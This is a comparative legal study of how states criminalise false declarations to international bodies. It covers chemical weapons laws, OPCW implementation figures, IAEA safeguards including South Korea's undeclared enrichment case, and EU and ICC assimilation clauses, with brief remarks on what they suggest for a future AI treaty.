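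American rules name officers and directors only for banned imports of chemicals. Under the eCFR's *Violations of the IEEPA subject to judicial enforcement proceedings* (2006), an officer, director or agent who knowingly takes part in such an import faces up to ten years in prison. The offence of failing to report has no equivalent clause. An executive who personally signs a false declaration can still be prosecuted under section 1001, which applies to whoever makes the statement.

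Australia's Act applies in full to its citizens abroad, so it covers a false declaration that an Australian signs in another country. New Zealand extends only the offences in Part 2 of its Act, which leaves out the false-document offence in Part 3. Singapore extends its weapons offences and its confidentiality offence. A Singaporean who leaks a company's data while abroad can therefore face trial at home, but the same clause does not apply to one who signs a false declaration there. A prosecutor might argue that the offence took place where the report arrived. That argument is harder to make under a law that punishes making the document than under Britain's, which punishes the answer to a notice. A British order of 1998 extended sections 17, 21, 22 and 23 to Jersey, with modifications.

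### Three tonnes reported as 0.8

Suppose a plant processed 3 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical last year, above the 1-tonne threshold for a full declaration. The manager knows the true figure but reports 0.8 tonnes, because a full declaration would name the plant's suppliers and customers. The plant was below the threshold in every earlier year. Routine inspections begin at 10 tonnes, so the lie does not affect whether inspectors come.

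In England the plant receives a notice under section 22, and the manager enters 0.8 tonnes on the form. The prosecution has to prove that the minister served the notice, that the answer was false and that the manager knew it was false. It does not have to prove that the figure mattered to anyone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The manager has also left out the details that a 3-tonne site must give, which could support a second charge of failing to comply with the notice.

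In Singapore the plant needs a licence to process any Schedule 2 chemical, except in mixtures below a set concentration. Operating without one carries the same maximum penalty as a false declaration, so the authorities probably know about the plant already. The manager's figure goes into a document under the reporting rules, and section 14 applies if it is false in a material particular. The defence might argue that the figure made no difference, since a 3-tonne plant would not have had routine inspections. That argument should fail, because the figure determined whether Singapore had to declare the plant to the OPCW at all. The defence would have a much better argument if the manager had reported 2.5 tonnes instead of 3, because the plant would still have been above the declaration threshold and below the inspection threshold.

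In the United States, a plant below the 1-tonne threshold does not have to file a declaration, so the easiest way to hide the 3 tonnes is to file nothing. That is a willful failure to submit a required report, which carries a maximum of one year in prison. Section 1001 fits this case poorly, because the manager has made no statement and the section covers concealment only if it involves a trick, scheme or device.

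If the manager sends in a form showing 0.8 tonnes, the bureau may return it, because its 2006 rule provides for returning declarations that the regulations do not require. For Schedule 1 chemicals, the rule requires the bureau to keep a copy of its covering letter but not of the declaration. The rule also adds a return procedure for Schedule 2. The government could then have a letter telling the plant that it had nothing to declare, but no copy of the false form. The manager would still have committed both offences, by making a false statement and by not filing the true declaration. If the bureau later asked how much the plant had processed and the manager again answered 0.8 tonnes, that answer would be strong evidence for a charge under section 1001.

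The English plant in the earlier example declared 9 tonnes after using 12, and both figures are above the 1-tonne threshold. An American plant that did the same would have filed its declaration on time, so the 1998 Act would probably not apply, and prosecutors would have to rely on section 1001 alone.

### If the error was careless

Suppose instead that the manager copied 0.8 from the wrong row of a spreadsheet. The British two-year offence would not apply, because the manager did not know the answer was false. Prosecutors could try the lesser offence of failing to comply with the notice without reasonable excuse, arguing that the notice required the true quantity and the manager did not give it. The defence would reply that Parliament created separate offences for missing answers and false ones, and required knowledge for false ones. A conviction for the lesser offence would carry a fine.

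Singapore's section 14 would not apply either, unless the manager had been reckless. An engineer's email warning that some batch records were missing could be enough to show recklessness, if the manager read it and signed anyway. For a simple mistake, prosecutors would have to use the offence of failing to supply the required particulars without reasonable cause, which carries a maximum of six months. They would meet the same objection as in Britain.

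American law is the most lenient towards carelessness. Even the civil penalty requires a willful failure, and the judge considers the degree of culpability only after finding a violation. Section 1001 applies only to people who act knowingly and willfully, so it does not make an honest mistake a crime.

Some wrong figures come from misunderstanding the counting rules. The American Act does not require anyone to report a mixture that contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical. If 2.2 of the plant's 3 tonnes passed through in an 8 percent solution, the correct figure in the United States is 0.8 tonnes. Singapore sets its own concentration limit by regulation, and Australia's 1994 Act counts a quantity only once if the same site both produces and processes it. A manager who applies the head office's rules to a foreign subsidiary can therefore report a wrong figure in good faith.

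A careless manager who later discovers the mistake may then commit an offence. In Britain, the original answer does not become a crime, because the offence is making a statement that one knows to be false, but repeating the figure in answer to the next notice would be a crime. In the United States, a manager who now knows that the plant had to file a declaration and still does not file it is willfully failing to submit a report. New Zealand gives some protection to a manager who admits the mistake. Section 28 requires people to answer even if the answer incriminates them, but prosecutors cannot use a self-incriminating statement against the person who made it, except on a charge of perjury about that statement. A corrected return showing 3 tonnes would probably have that protection.

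## How many states have passed the laws the convention requires, and what moved them to do so?

The chemical weapons laws of Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore all cover the initial measures that the OPCW expects of every member state. About a third of the members have not reported a law that does so. According to the OPCW's 2025 review, 166 of the 193 member states had reported implementing legislation by 31 July, 28 years after the convention came into force. Of these, 130 covered all the initial measures and 36 covered some of them. The other 27 states had either reported that they had no law yet or reported nothing. The convention still had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026).

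In 2013, the first year in which the OPCW counted this way, 107 states had legislation covering all the initial measures, 35 had legislation covering some of them, and 47 had none. The number with full coverage rose by 23 over the next twelve years, or about two a year. At that pace, the 63 states that still fall short would not all have full coverage until the late 2050s.

### Bans before reporting rules

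More states have banned chemical weapons than have required companies to report on ordinary chemicals. By July 2025, 153 states had reported a full ban on the weapons, and 150 had reported criminal penalties for breaking it. Only 118 had reported full rules for collecting figures such as the English plant's tonnage of a Schedule 2 chemical, and 13 more had partial rules.

| Measure that states report having in full | 2013 | 2025 |
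|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Penal law that follows nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Reporting of imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals | 98 | 133 |
| Reporting of production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals | 95 | 118 |
| Declarations by other chemical production facilities | 96 | 118 |
| Access for inspectors | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

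Rules on reporting trade have spread faster than rules on reporting what happens inside a plant. One likely reason is that the OPCW expects every member to report trade in scheduled chemicals, but expects rules on production only from states with plants that must be declared.

Belgium, which has a large chemical industry, was an example of the gap in 2012. The OPCW credited it with a weapons ban, penalties, extraterritorial jurisdiction and every prohibition on trading scheduled chemicals, but not with legislation covering "all key areas". The only key areas left were the control rules for chemicals and plants, including declaration requirements and their penalties. Either Belgium had not finished those rules or it had not shown the OPCW that it had. By 2025 it was among the 130.

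"Other chemical production facilities" are plants that make organic chemicals outside the three schedules. The OPCW's heading for these measures contains the words "including penalties", so the figure of 118 comes closest to a count of states that attach a penalty to declarations. But it covers administrative fines as well as crimes, and it does not distinguish false declarations from missing ones.

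The figure of 132 for extraterritorial jurisdiction includes only extensions of the weapons ban. Britain is therefore counted, although its false-statement offence does not expressly cover acts abroad. At least 18 states have full penalties for weapons offences at home but have not fully extended them to nationals abroad.

The OPCW's charts appear to show that the number of states with rules for initial declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. These declarations are the reports that a state files on its relevant plants when it joins the convention. But only 142 states had reported any legislation in 2013, so the 177 cannot have been a count of laws. It may have been the number of states that had filed initial declarations. The fall is therefore not evidence that states repealed their rules.

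### Where the gaps are

The OPCW sorts its members into five regional groups. The table shows where each group stood in July 2025, and the last column covers states that had updated their laws to match the changes to the list of chemicals that members agreed in 2019.

| Region | Members | All initial measures | Some | None or no report | 2019 changes in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
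| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Western European and other states | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

More than half of the states with no reported law are in Africa. In the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of the Implementation of Article VII* (2021), 23 of the 75 states without full coverage were small island developing states, which have no large chemical industry and trade few chemicals. Their missing laws have little practical effect on declarations, because hardly any company there has anything to declare.

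Poverty and size do not explain every gap. Iceland, Andorra, San Marino, Kuwait and Bahrain have only partial legislation. The OPCW attributes the delay in the three European states to the difficulty of making the subject a priority. Syria, whose former government used chemical weapons, has no reported law. The OPCW has been in contact with the new authorities since the government changed in December 2024.

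Eastern Europe has the best record, although in 2004 the OPCW's staff listed some of its states among those with particular difficulties. The OPCW does not explain the improvement in its 2025 review. Eleven of the region's 23 states belong to the European Union, whose own rules on trade in sensitive chemicals may have helped, but those rules cannot explain the progress of Russia, Belarus or Azerbaijan, which are not members.

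### Laws that fall out of date

In November 2019 the member states changed Schedule 1, and the changes bound every member from 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had put them into national law, either by amending it or because their law followed the convention's list automatically. Another 12 were working on doing so. The remaining 99 had not put the changes into national law or had not told the OPCW whether they had.

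At least 48 of the 130 states with full coverage had not confirmed that their laws used the current list, since a state with no law cannot have updated it. In Eastern Europe, 11 of the 23 had not.

This matters for false declarations because a company can only be guilty of misreporting a chemical that the law requires it to report. The OPCW found at least four ways in which national laws refer to the convention's list. Some copy it into the statute, others copy it into regulations or a national control list, and others refer to the list in the convention. A country that copies the list has to amend its copy each time the list changes. Until it does, a plant that handles a newly listed chemical may have no duty under national law to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical. An AI treaty would face this problem more often, because the thresholds for what developers must report would probably change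 faster than the convention's list of chemicals.

### Why 130 is not the number of states that punish a false declaration

The initial measures do not include an offence of making false declarations, so the 130 states include both Kiribati, whose chemical weapons Act contains that offence, and the United States, whose Act does not.

The number of states that punish false declarations could be lower or higher than 130. None of the indicators in the 2025 review separates false declarations from other breaches. Some of the 130 may have copied the OPCW's sample clause, which mentions false information only in a footnote. Some of the other 63 may have a general offence of lying to officials that would cover a chemical declaration. The OPCW holds the text of some or all of the measures of 159 states, so a lawyer could learn a good deal by reading them.

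The review also depends on what governments report about themselves. Some National Authorities told the OPCW that they did not have a full picture of their country's laws on the subject because other ministries do not tell them about changes. A few governments reported less complete legislation in 2025 than before, and some corrected their answers after the OPCW queried them. Some countries also put their chemical weapons offences in a general penal code that does not define a chemical weapon, and the OPCW's lawyers then have to judge whether the treaty's definition applies.

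When a state does not reply to the yearly questionnaire, the OPCW generally carries its old entry forward. In 2025, 136 states replied and 57 did not. Only 53 replied in 2014 and again in 2015, so most entries in those years were carried forward. States without legislation are the least likely to reply. Nine of the 27 did so in 2025, down from 14 of 29 in the OPCW's 2024 review. A missing reply does not show whether a government has passed a law without reporting it.

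The count can change when no parliament has voted, because it depends on the OPCW's assessment of each state's laws. In 2025 it rose from 128 to 130 because the OPCW moved the Philippines and Samoa into the group with full coverage, after considering their latest submissions and reviewing the information it had on their laws. The OPCW does not state whether either country had passed anything new that year. The count fell from 119 to 118 in 2021, the year discussions and a legal review led the OPCW to correct one state's entry. Andorra had full marks in the OPCW's 2012 tables, partly based on its own answers to a questionnaire, but only partial coverage in 2025. This is more likely due to a stricter reading of the same law than to a repeal.

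The number of states with additional measures is even harder to track over time. In 2021 the OPCW reported that 103 states had adopted all of them, but its 2025 figure of 126 counts states that had adopted one or more. Some of those 126 have reported no declarable plants, and some states that do have such plants have reported no additional measures. The OPCW does not publish how many states with declarable plants lack a law requiring those plants to report, which is the number that matters most for false declarations.

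### The 2003 action plan

The member states made their main attempt to speed up legislation in 2003. In the spring, at their first conference to review the convention, they agreed to draw up a plan, and in October they adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence, 2005) covers the plan's first year, which Spence followed from The Hague as a researcher for the Harvard Sussex Program on chemical and biological weapons.

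The plan gave every member until the yearly conference of November 2005 to pass the necessary laws, including penal legislation. Each member was also to set its own target dates for the steps along the way. The OPCW's staff would find out why states were behind, help them draft laws if asked, and report on progress to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, at every other session. The plan encouraged states with experience to advise the others.

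It was much vaguer about what would happen to a state that missed the deadline. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, this was the last point of substance the negotiators settled. The Director-General met the ambassadors of the United States, Britain, India and Iran on 9 October, and they agreed on "any necessary measures if appropriate", though India and Iran still wanted approval from their capitals. A government could read that wording as a threat or as no commitment to act.

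The first results were poor. In February 2004, 52 of 160 members had legislation covering the areas the OPCW considered key to enforcement. By June, 53 of 164 did, and only 64 states had sent in the text of their measures. Few governments had formally responded to the plan's requests, and few had offered to help others. But eight months is a short time for a parliament to pass a law, so these figures are not a fair test of the plan.

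The members did not meet the deadline for passing these laws. The conference that was supposed to conclude the work reaffirmed in the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) that every state must legislate, and stressed that those that had not done so must act without delay. In July 2012 the OPCW counted 88 states, 47 percent of the membership, whose legislation covered all key areas.

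Even so, legislation probably spread faster in the years after the plan than it has since. The number of states with laws covering the "key" areas rose from 52 in early 2004 to 88 in 2012, or about four a year, if the OPCW meant roughly the same thing by "key" on both dates. Since 2013, the number with the initial measures has risen by about two a year, even though those measures are an easier test because they leave out the rules for plants. Because the test changed, the 88 states counted in 2012 and the 107 counted in 2013 do not belong in one series. The early gains may have come from the governments that found it easiest to legislate, so the slowdown does not prove that the plan had led other governments to act.

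### Joining is easier than legislating

When the members adopted the plan on legislation, the Executive Council had just approved a second plan, to persuade the remaining countries to join the convention. It used much the same methods, with visits, regional workshops, progress reports and offers of help, and produced results sooner. Membership rose from 154 countries in October 2003 to 167 in February 2005.

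The convention limits its members' trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined. In 2003 the OPCW's staff listed enforcing these restrictions among the steps that could help bring countries in. The restrictions end when a country joins, whether or not it has passed a law. Trade cannot have been the only motive for joining, because Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands joined in 2004 and have little use for industrial chemicals. The OPCW's visits and how little joining required of them may have been enough to persuade states like these.

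Of the nine countries that Spence lists as joining the convention in 2004, only Madagascar and Saint Kitts and Nevis had legislation covering all the initial measures by the time of the OPCW's 2025 review. Rwanda had legislation covering some of them. Chad, Libya, the Marshall Islands, Sierra Leone, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu had still reported no legislation.

Members have a much better record on the duties that do not require legislation. In June 2004, 128 of 164 states had named a National Authority, and by 2025 all 193 except Somalia had done so. A minister can quickly give the job to an existing office. Passing a law takes legislative time that is also needed for other bills, and the government that sponsors it gains almost nothing.

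An AI treaty that admitted states before they passed the required laws would probably get the same result. Missing laws would do more harm under such a treaty, because frontier developers work in only a few countries, and one country's failure to pass its law could let a developer make false declarations without criminal penalty. The problem would also be easier to fix, since the treaty's members would have few legislatures to persuade.

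### Other reasons to legislate

The UN Security Council also asked for these laws. In April 2004, six months after the action plan, it adopted resolution 1540, which obliges all states to have laws that keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The OPCW (2026) still works with the committee that oversees the resolution, and describes the resolution and the convention as "mutually reinforcing" on national legislation, chemical security and border controls.

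A government that banned private chemical weapons after 2004 would have satisfied both the resolution and the convention, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of the pattern in the figures fits the resolution well. The resolution is aimed at people who acquire weapons, and the weapons ban is the part of the convention that most states have put into law. The resolution gives states much less reason to regulate how a paint or pesticide manufacturer reports its annual tonnage, and those rules have lagged behind. But Article VII of the convention is also clearest about the ban, and would by itself lead states to pass the laws in the same order.

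Before the resolution, the OPCW was already citing the threat of terrorism to make its case. In a paper for the 2003 review conference, its staff called wider membership a "priority contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". That argument would have appealed to interior ministries with little interest in a disarmament treaty.

### What legal help can do

The explanations that governments give for the delay have hardly changed since 2004. That year the OPCW's Director-General reported that states lacked awareness of the convention, did not give it priority, lacked money and experience, and had been slow to set up National Authorities. The OPCW's 2025 list consisted of other priorities, elections that bring in politicians who have to be briefed again, poor coordination between ministries, staff turnover and a shortage of lawyers who can draft the text. Neither list includes an objection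 to the content of the law, perhaps partly because governments are more comfortable citing a shortage of staff.

Legal assistance is designed for governments that want to legislate but lack the skills. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW's lawyers commented on draft or existing laws from six states, paired ten states in five partnerships, and held a regional conference for African countries without full legislation. They also invited four decision-makers from one country to learn why the law mattered and advised its delegation on how to get a bill adopted. Iceland and Kuwait are more likely to need this last kind of help, which is closer to lobbying than to drafting.

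Whether the help works is uncertain. Governments have to ask for it, and those that do are probably already planning a law, so comparing them with the others would overstate the programme's effect. The OPCW credits its closer contact with Pacific countries for Samoa's report that its legislation was complete. This shows that the contact improved Samoa's reporting, and it may also have improved the legislation.

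Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement by non-governmental organisations to the yearly conference, noted that the number of states with full coverage had grown by only two in a year. They argued that direct help tailored to each country is the best remedy. Their groups, which include the London-based VERTIC, provide that kind of help and asked member states to consider funding it. They did not compare countries that had received this help with countries that had not.

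Of the 27 states with no reported legislation in 2025, 25 had told the OPCW at some point that they were working on a draft. Some drafts had been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia had abandoned theirs and planned to start again.

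## How do other regimes make a lie to an international body a crime at home?

Other international bodies also depend on information they cannot easily check, and states have found three main ways to punish people who lie to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learns about nuclear material through governments, much as the OPCW learns about chemicals, so each state has to write its own offence. The International Criminal Court and the EU's Court of Justice hear witnesses directly, and their member states have agreed to punish certain lies to these courts as they punish lies to national courts. Under the Euratom Treaty, nuclear operators in the EU report to the European Commission, which can sanction companies directly.

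### Nuclear accounts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the accounts, reports and inspections used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these states signs an agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out what the agreements should contain.

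Under INFCIRC/153 the state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the results. The system divides nuclear sites into "material balance areas". For each area, the operator measures what comes in, what goes out and, at each inventory, what is on hand. If an area starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, the operator should find 90 kg at the next inventory. If it finds 88 kg, the 2 kg difference is "material unaccounted for".

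The IAEA has to report the amount unaccounted for in each area and the limits of accuracy, since nobody can measure uranium perfectly. A gap of 2 kg may come from theft, a false entry or measurement error, so the accounts alone will rarely prove that a manager lied. An operator who understates the receipts and the stock by the same amount leaves no gap at all. Catching that requires comparing the receipts with the supplier's figures or measuring the stock again, and INFCIRC/153 provides for both.

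Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, INFCIRC/153 does not require states to enact penal legislation. Its closest requirement is that the national system include provisions to ensure that "accounting procedures and arrangements are being operated correctly". A state can satisfy that with licence conditions, administrative fines or criminal offences.

The IAEA's own remedies are aimed at the state, and the operator who supplied a false figure has no part in the procedure. If the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council and suspend the state's assistance or membership rights. But it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

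### Britain's second version of the offence

Britain has nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards voluntarily. It also has a further agreement with the IAEA, an Additional Protocol, which extends reporting beyond nuclear accounts to areas such as research and development and certain imports and exports, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*. Parliament passed the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* to implement the protocol.

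The Act uses the same system of notices as the Chemical Weapons Act of four years earlier, but Parliament defined the offence of giving false information differently.

| | Chemical Weapons Act 1996, section 22 | Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000, section 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental element | Knowingly | Knowingly or recklessly |
| Materiality | No requirement | "Material particular" |
| False information volunteered without a notice | Not covered | Covered |
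| Lie to an international inspector | Not covered | Covered during visits under the Additional Protocol |
| Maximum penalty for lying | Two years, a fine, or both | Two years, a fine, or both |
| Maximum penalty for not answering a notice | A fine | A fine |

The official note on the nuclear offence, *Section 7*, confirms that it applies "whether the information is given voluntarily or not". A manager who phones the regulator with an invented figure before any notice arrives can therefore commit the offence. The nuclear offence is narrower in one respect, because prosecutors must show that the false detail was material.

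The Act as passed named the minister and IAEA inspectors as recipients of the information. The later wording, *Giving false or misleading information*, replaces the minister with the Office for Nuclear Regulation and keeps the inspectors. Section 7 is therefore one of the few offences in national law that expressly cover lying directly to an international body's staff. Among IAEA staff, it covers only inspectors using their powers under section 5, which gives them access to places in Britain under the Additional Protocol. Inspections of ordinary nuclear accounts take place under a 1978 Act, and the offence in its section on inspectors carries only a fine. Section 7 does not mention false letters sent to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

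The 2000 Act also makes it harder to benefit from withholding information. A magistrate can issue a warrant to search for documents if a person refuses to answer a notice, or before anyone refuses if the documents are likely to disappear. A person who failed to keep the necessary records will find it harder to claim a reasonable excuse for not answering. An employee can volunteer information despite any duty of secrecy if there is reasonable cause to believe that the protocol requires it.

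Ordinary nuclear accounts come under separate British rules, which have applied since the end of 2020. An operator who fails to declare a plant's basic technical characteristics faces up to two years in prison, the same maximum as for a lie under section 7. It is also an offence to interfere with safeguards equipment so that it gives significantly different information about nuclear material. A person can commit that offence without making any statement, so the rules cover deceiving a regulator through its instruments as well as its forms.

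The United States treats false safeguards reports much as it treats false chemical declarations. Its nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, so a knowingly false report can be prosecuted under section 1001, the general law on false statements. The Atomic Energy Act also makes it a crime to willfully break the commission's reporting rules.

### The IAEA's model law

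The IAEA's *Handbook on Nuclear Law: Implementing Legislation* (2010) contains model clauses for governments, as the OPCW's kit does. Its safeguards chapter requires anyone licensed to handle nuclear material to keep records, submit reports to a national body, measure the material, take inventories, and promptly report losses above a set limit. Anyone who plans research on the nuclear fuel cycle must inform the national body before starting. Another clause requires licence holders to cooperate fully with the IAEA itself, including by promptly providing all necessary information.

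The safeguards chapter of the IAEA's handbook has no separate offence for a false report. The handbook relies on a general clause in an earlier chapter, which makes it an offence to violate the law, the regulations or the terms of a licence. The OPCW's kit has the same weakness, although a footnote explains that its clause covers false information. A prosecutor using the IAEA's clauses could argue that a false report breaks the duty to provide all necessary information. That is a better argument than the American one about a "failure" to submit a report, because the IAEA's clause describes what the operator has to provide as well as the act of reporting.

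The mental element is a bigger obstacle. Under the model clause on criminal penalties, a court can impose a fine or prison only on a person who breaks the law "intentionally and with a criminal motive". Lawyers usually distinguish intention, which concerns what a person meant to do, from motive, which concerns why. A plant manager might alter the inventory to hide a loss of uranium because he would lose his job over a bad audit. He would have acted intentionally, but his lawyer could argue that wanting to keep his job is not a criminal motive. A legislature that copied the clause would create a much narrower offence than the British one, which covers recklessness.

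The handbook reserves criminal penalties for particularly serious violations. It notes that suspending or revoking a licence can hurt a company more than a fine, because the company can no longer do business. The regulator can impose those measures itself and refer the worst cases to prosecutors. This works for a nuclear operator, which needs a licence every day, but a company that has already received what it applied for may have less to lose.

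From 1974, the IAEA's "small quantities protocol" suspended most of the detailed safeguards rules for states with little or no nuclear material. These states still had to keep an accounting system and report imports and exports, but they did not have to provide an initial report on their material, and the IAEA could not routinely check whether they still qualified. In 2005 the Board of Governors decided this was a weakness. Under the revised protocol, these states must provide an initial report, and the IAEA can inspect them.

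### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government-funded laboratory, used lasers to enrich uranium, and nobody declared the work to the IAEA. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at high levels, a bomb.

According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the equipment was originally for separating forms of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The scientists produced about 0.2 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 10 percent. The institute suggests that KAERI thought it could conceal the experiments because the amount was small. An accounting system that tracks kilograms could easily miss it.

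The Additional Protocol led South Korea to disclose the experiments. It took effect there on 19 February 2004 and required a much broader declaration. KAERI told the science ministry about the experiments in late June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) dates the government's disclosure to 23 August, as it submitted its first declaration under the protocol. According to an IAEA statement, the government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge, on a laboratory scale, and had stopped.

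This explanation did not protect the state from being found in breach of its obligations. In the Nautilus Institute's view, the ministry breached the safeguards agreement by failing to report the experiment, even though it had not known about it. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, also said that South Korea had been required to report the work. KAERI was a public laboratory, so it was easier to hold the state to account for what its scientists did. But the state has the duty to report all nuclear material, and INFCIRC/153 has no exception for a government whose own operators deceive it.

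Inspectors in South Korea found more than the laser experiments. Arms Control Today's *IAEA* (2004) reported that the undeclared activities went back more than 20 years and included producing plutonium. ElBaradei sent his report to the Board on 11 November, and the Board ended its discussion on 26 November, about three months after the disclosure. The Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, called the failure to report a serious concern and noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). The Board did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

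Critics thought the Board had been too lenient. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), which is openly critical of the IAEA, called the outcome "a free pass" and claimed that South Korean officials had pressed ElBaradei not to mention the enrichment in his report. It quoted David Albright, who ran a Washington institute on nuclear proliferation, as saying that the scientists had made "something close to bomb-grade" uranium. Albright can only have meant the most enriched part of the material, since the average was 10 percent. The scientists made only 0.2 grams, which supports the Board's decision but does not settle what they were trying to learn.

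The proceedings in Vienna were about the Republic of Korea. The Board had no power over the scientists, and INFCIRC/153 did not entitle it to ask for their prosecution. Any punishment was a matter for South Korean law, and the Board could close the case without knowing whether anyone would be punished.

Suppose the same experiments had been done in a British laboratory in 2000, and that in 2004 the authorities had served a notice asking about its research on enrichment. Under the Nuclear Safeguards Act, a notice can cover events from before the Act came into force. If the laboratory's answer left out the laser work, the person who gave it could face two years in prison. The defence might argue that 0.2 grams was not material, but the notice asked about research, which the omission would have hidden. If the laboratory had not answered at all, the maximum penalty would have been a fine.

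A stronger criminal law might have discouraged disclosure in the South Korean case. The IAEA learned of the laser experiments because KAERI told the ministry about them, four years late. Scientists who expected to go to prison for the earlier omission would have had good reason to leave the experiments out of the new declaration too. New Zealand's chemical weapons law reduces this problem by preventing prosecutors from using a person's own admission against them.

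### Lies told to an international court

An assimilation clause requires a state to treat an offence against an international body as it treats the same offence against its own institutions. The state extends a law it already has, so it does not have to create a new crime or decide how serious it is.

Article 70 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains such a clause. It first gives the court itself the power to punish people who intentionally interfere with its work. The offences include giving false testimony under a duty to tell the truth, knowingly presenting false or forged evidence, and corruptly influencing a witness. The court can impose up to five years in prison, a fine, or both.

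Paragraph 4 requires each member state to extend its criminal laws against interfering with its own investigations and courts to the offences in Article 70, when someone commits them on its territory or one of its nationals commits them anywhere. If the court asks, the state must submit the case to its prosecutors, who must treat it diligently and devote enough resources to it. The state does not have to guarantee a conviction, or even a trial, because its prosecutors may decide that the evidence is too weak.

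This clause settles several points that the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves open. It specifies the conduct it covers, including which false statements, and to whom those statements must be made. It also applies to false statements that nationals make abroad.

The International Criminal Court can prosecute offences under Article 70 itself, without depending on national prosecutors. In 2016, in its best-known Article 70 case, it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician on trial for war crimes, and four associates, including his lead lawyer, of offences connected with bribing defence witnesses. The OPCW and the IAEA have no court of their own, so a body like them would have to rely entirely on states' duty to make lying to it a crime.

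Article 30 of the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union requires a member state to treat a witness or expert who breaks an oath before the Court of Justice as if the offence had taken place before one of its own civil courts. If the Court of Justice requests it, the state must prosecute the offender. This duty is stricter than the one in the Rome Statute, which requires the state only to submit the case to its prosecutors.

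Both clauses are narrow, and neither would cover a company's annual report to an EU agency. Article 30 applies only to witnesses and experts who break an oath. Neither clause makes penalties equal, since a state that punishes perjury lightly in its own courts can do the same here. A state with no offence for a particular kind of lie might also argue that it has no law to extend. Courts rarely face this problem because perjury is a crime almost everywhere, but states differ much more in how they treat false statements on official forms.

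### Yugoslav maize declared as Greek

A written assimilation clause is not always necessary. In 1986, traders shipped two consignments of maize from Greece to Belgium with papers declaring it to be Greek. It came from Yugoslavia, which was outside the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. The false declaration let the traders avoid a levy on outside imports, money that belonged to the Community's budget. The European Commission concluded that Greek officials had helped with the fraud and that others had tried to cover it up.

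The Commission asked Greece to pay over the missing levy, recover it from the people responsible and take proceedings against them. When Greece did not, the Commission took it to the Court of Justice, which ruled against Greece in 1989 (*Commission v Greece*, Case 68/88).

Community law did not specify what penalty Greece should impose for a false declaration of origin. The court relied on member states' general duty under the Community's founding treaty to take all appropriate measures to fulfil their obligations. The opening sentence of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention might be used in a similar way. The court held that this duty requires a state to penalise a breach of Community law under conditions similar to those for a breach of national law of the same nature and importance. The penalty must also be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, however the state punishes comparable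 breaches of its own law. The court added that national authorities must pursue breaches of Community law as diligently as breaches of national law.

The second requirement matters because equal treatment alone would let a state with weak penalties apply the same weak penalties to offences against the Community. The judgment still left the choice of penalty to the state. If Greece normally punished false customs papers with prison, it had to do the same for the false maize papers, but if it normally imposed administrative fines, it could use them here as long as they were high enough to deter.

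The case is the best evidence that a general duty to implement a treaty is not too vague to enforce. But it depended on the Commission's power to sue a member state for failing to act, and on a court whose judgments bound that state. The OPCW has neither.

In *Commission v Greece*, traders gave false papers to national authorities, and the Community was the victim because it lost the levy. The rule did not depend on the traders writing to the Commission. The same approach would suit a declaration that goes first to a National Authority and then to an international body.

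### From equal treatment to a common offence

The EU's member states later wrote the principle into their treaties. Under what is now Article 325 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they must take the same measures against fraud on the EU's finances as they take against fraud on their own. In 1995 they signed a convention that required them to make such fraud a crime. Directive 2017/1371 went further, and states had until July 2019 to put it into national law.

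The directive itself defines the offence as intentionally using or presenting "false, incorrect or incomplete" statements or documents, with the effect that someone wrongly obtains or keeps EU money. It also covers failing to disclose information that the person had a specific duty to disclose, with the same effect. A similar rule protects the EU's revenue, and today it would cover maize declared with a false origin. Attempts are also punishable.

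The directive requires states to set a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison when the damage or gain is considerable, which it presumes above €100,000. Below €10,000, states may use sanctions that are not criminal. They must make companies liable and be able to try offences committed on their territory or by their nationals. These are minimum rules, so states can be stricter.

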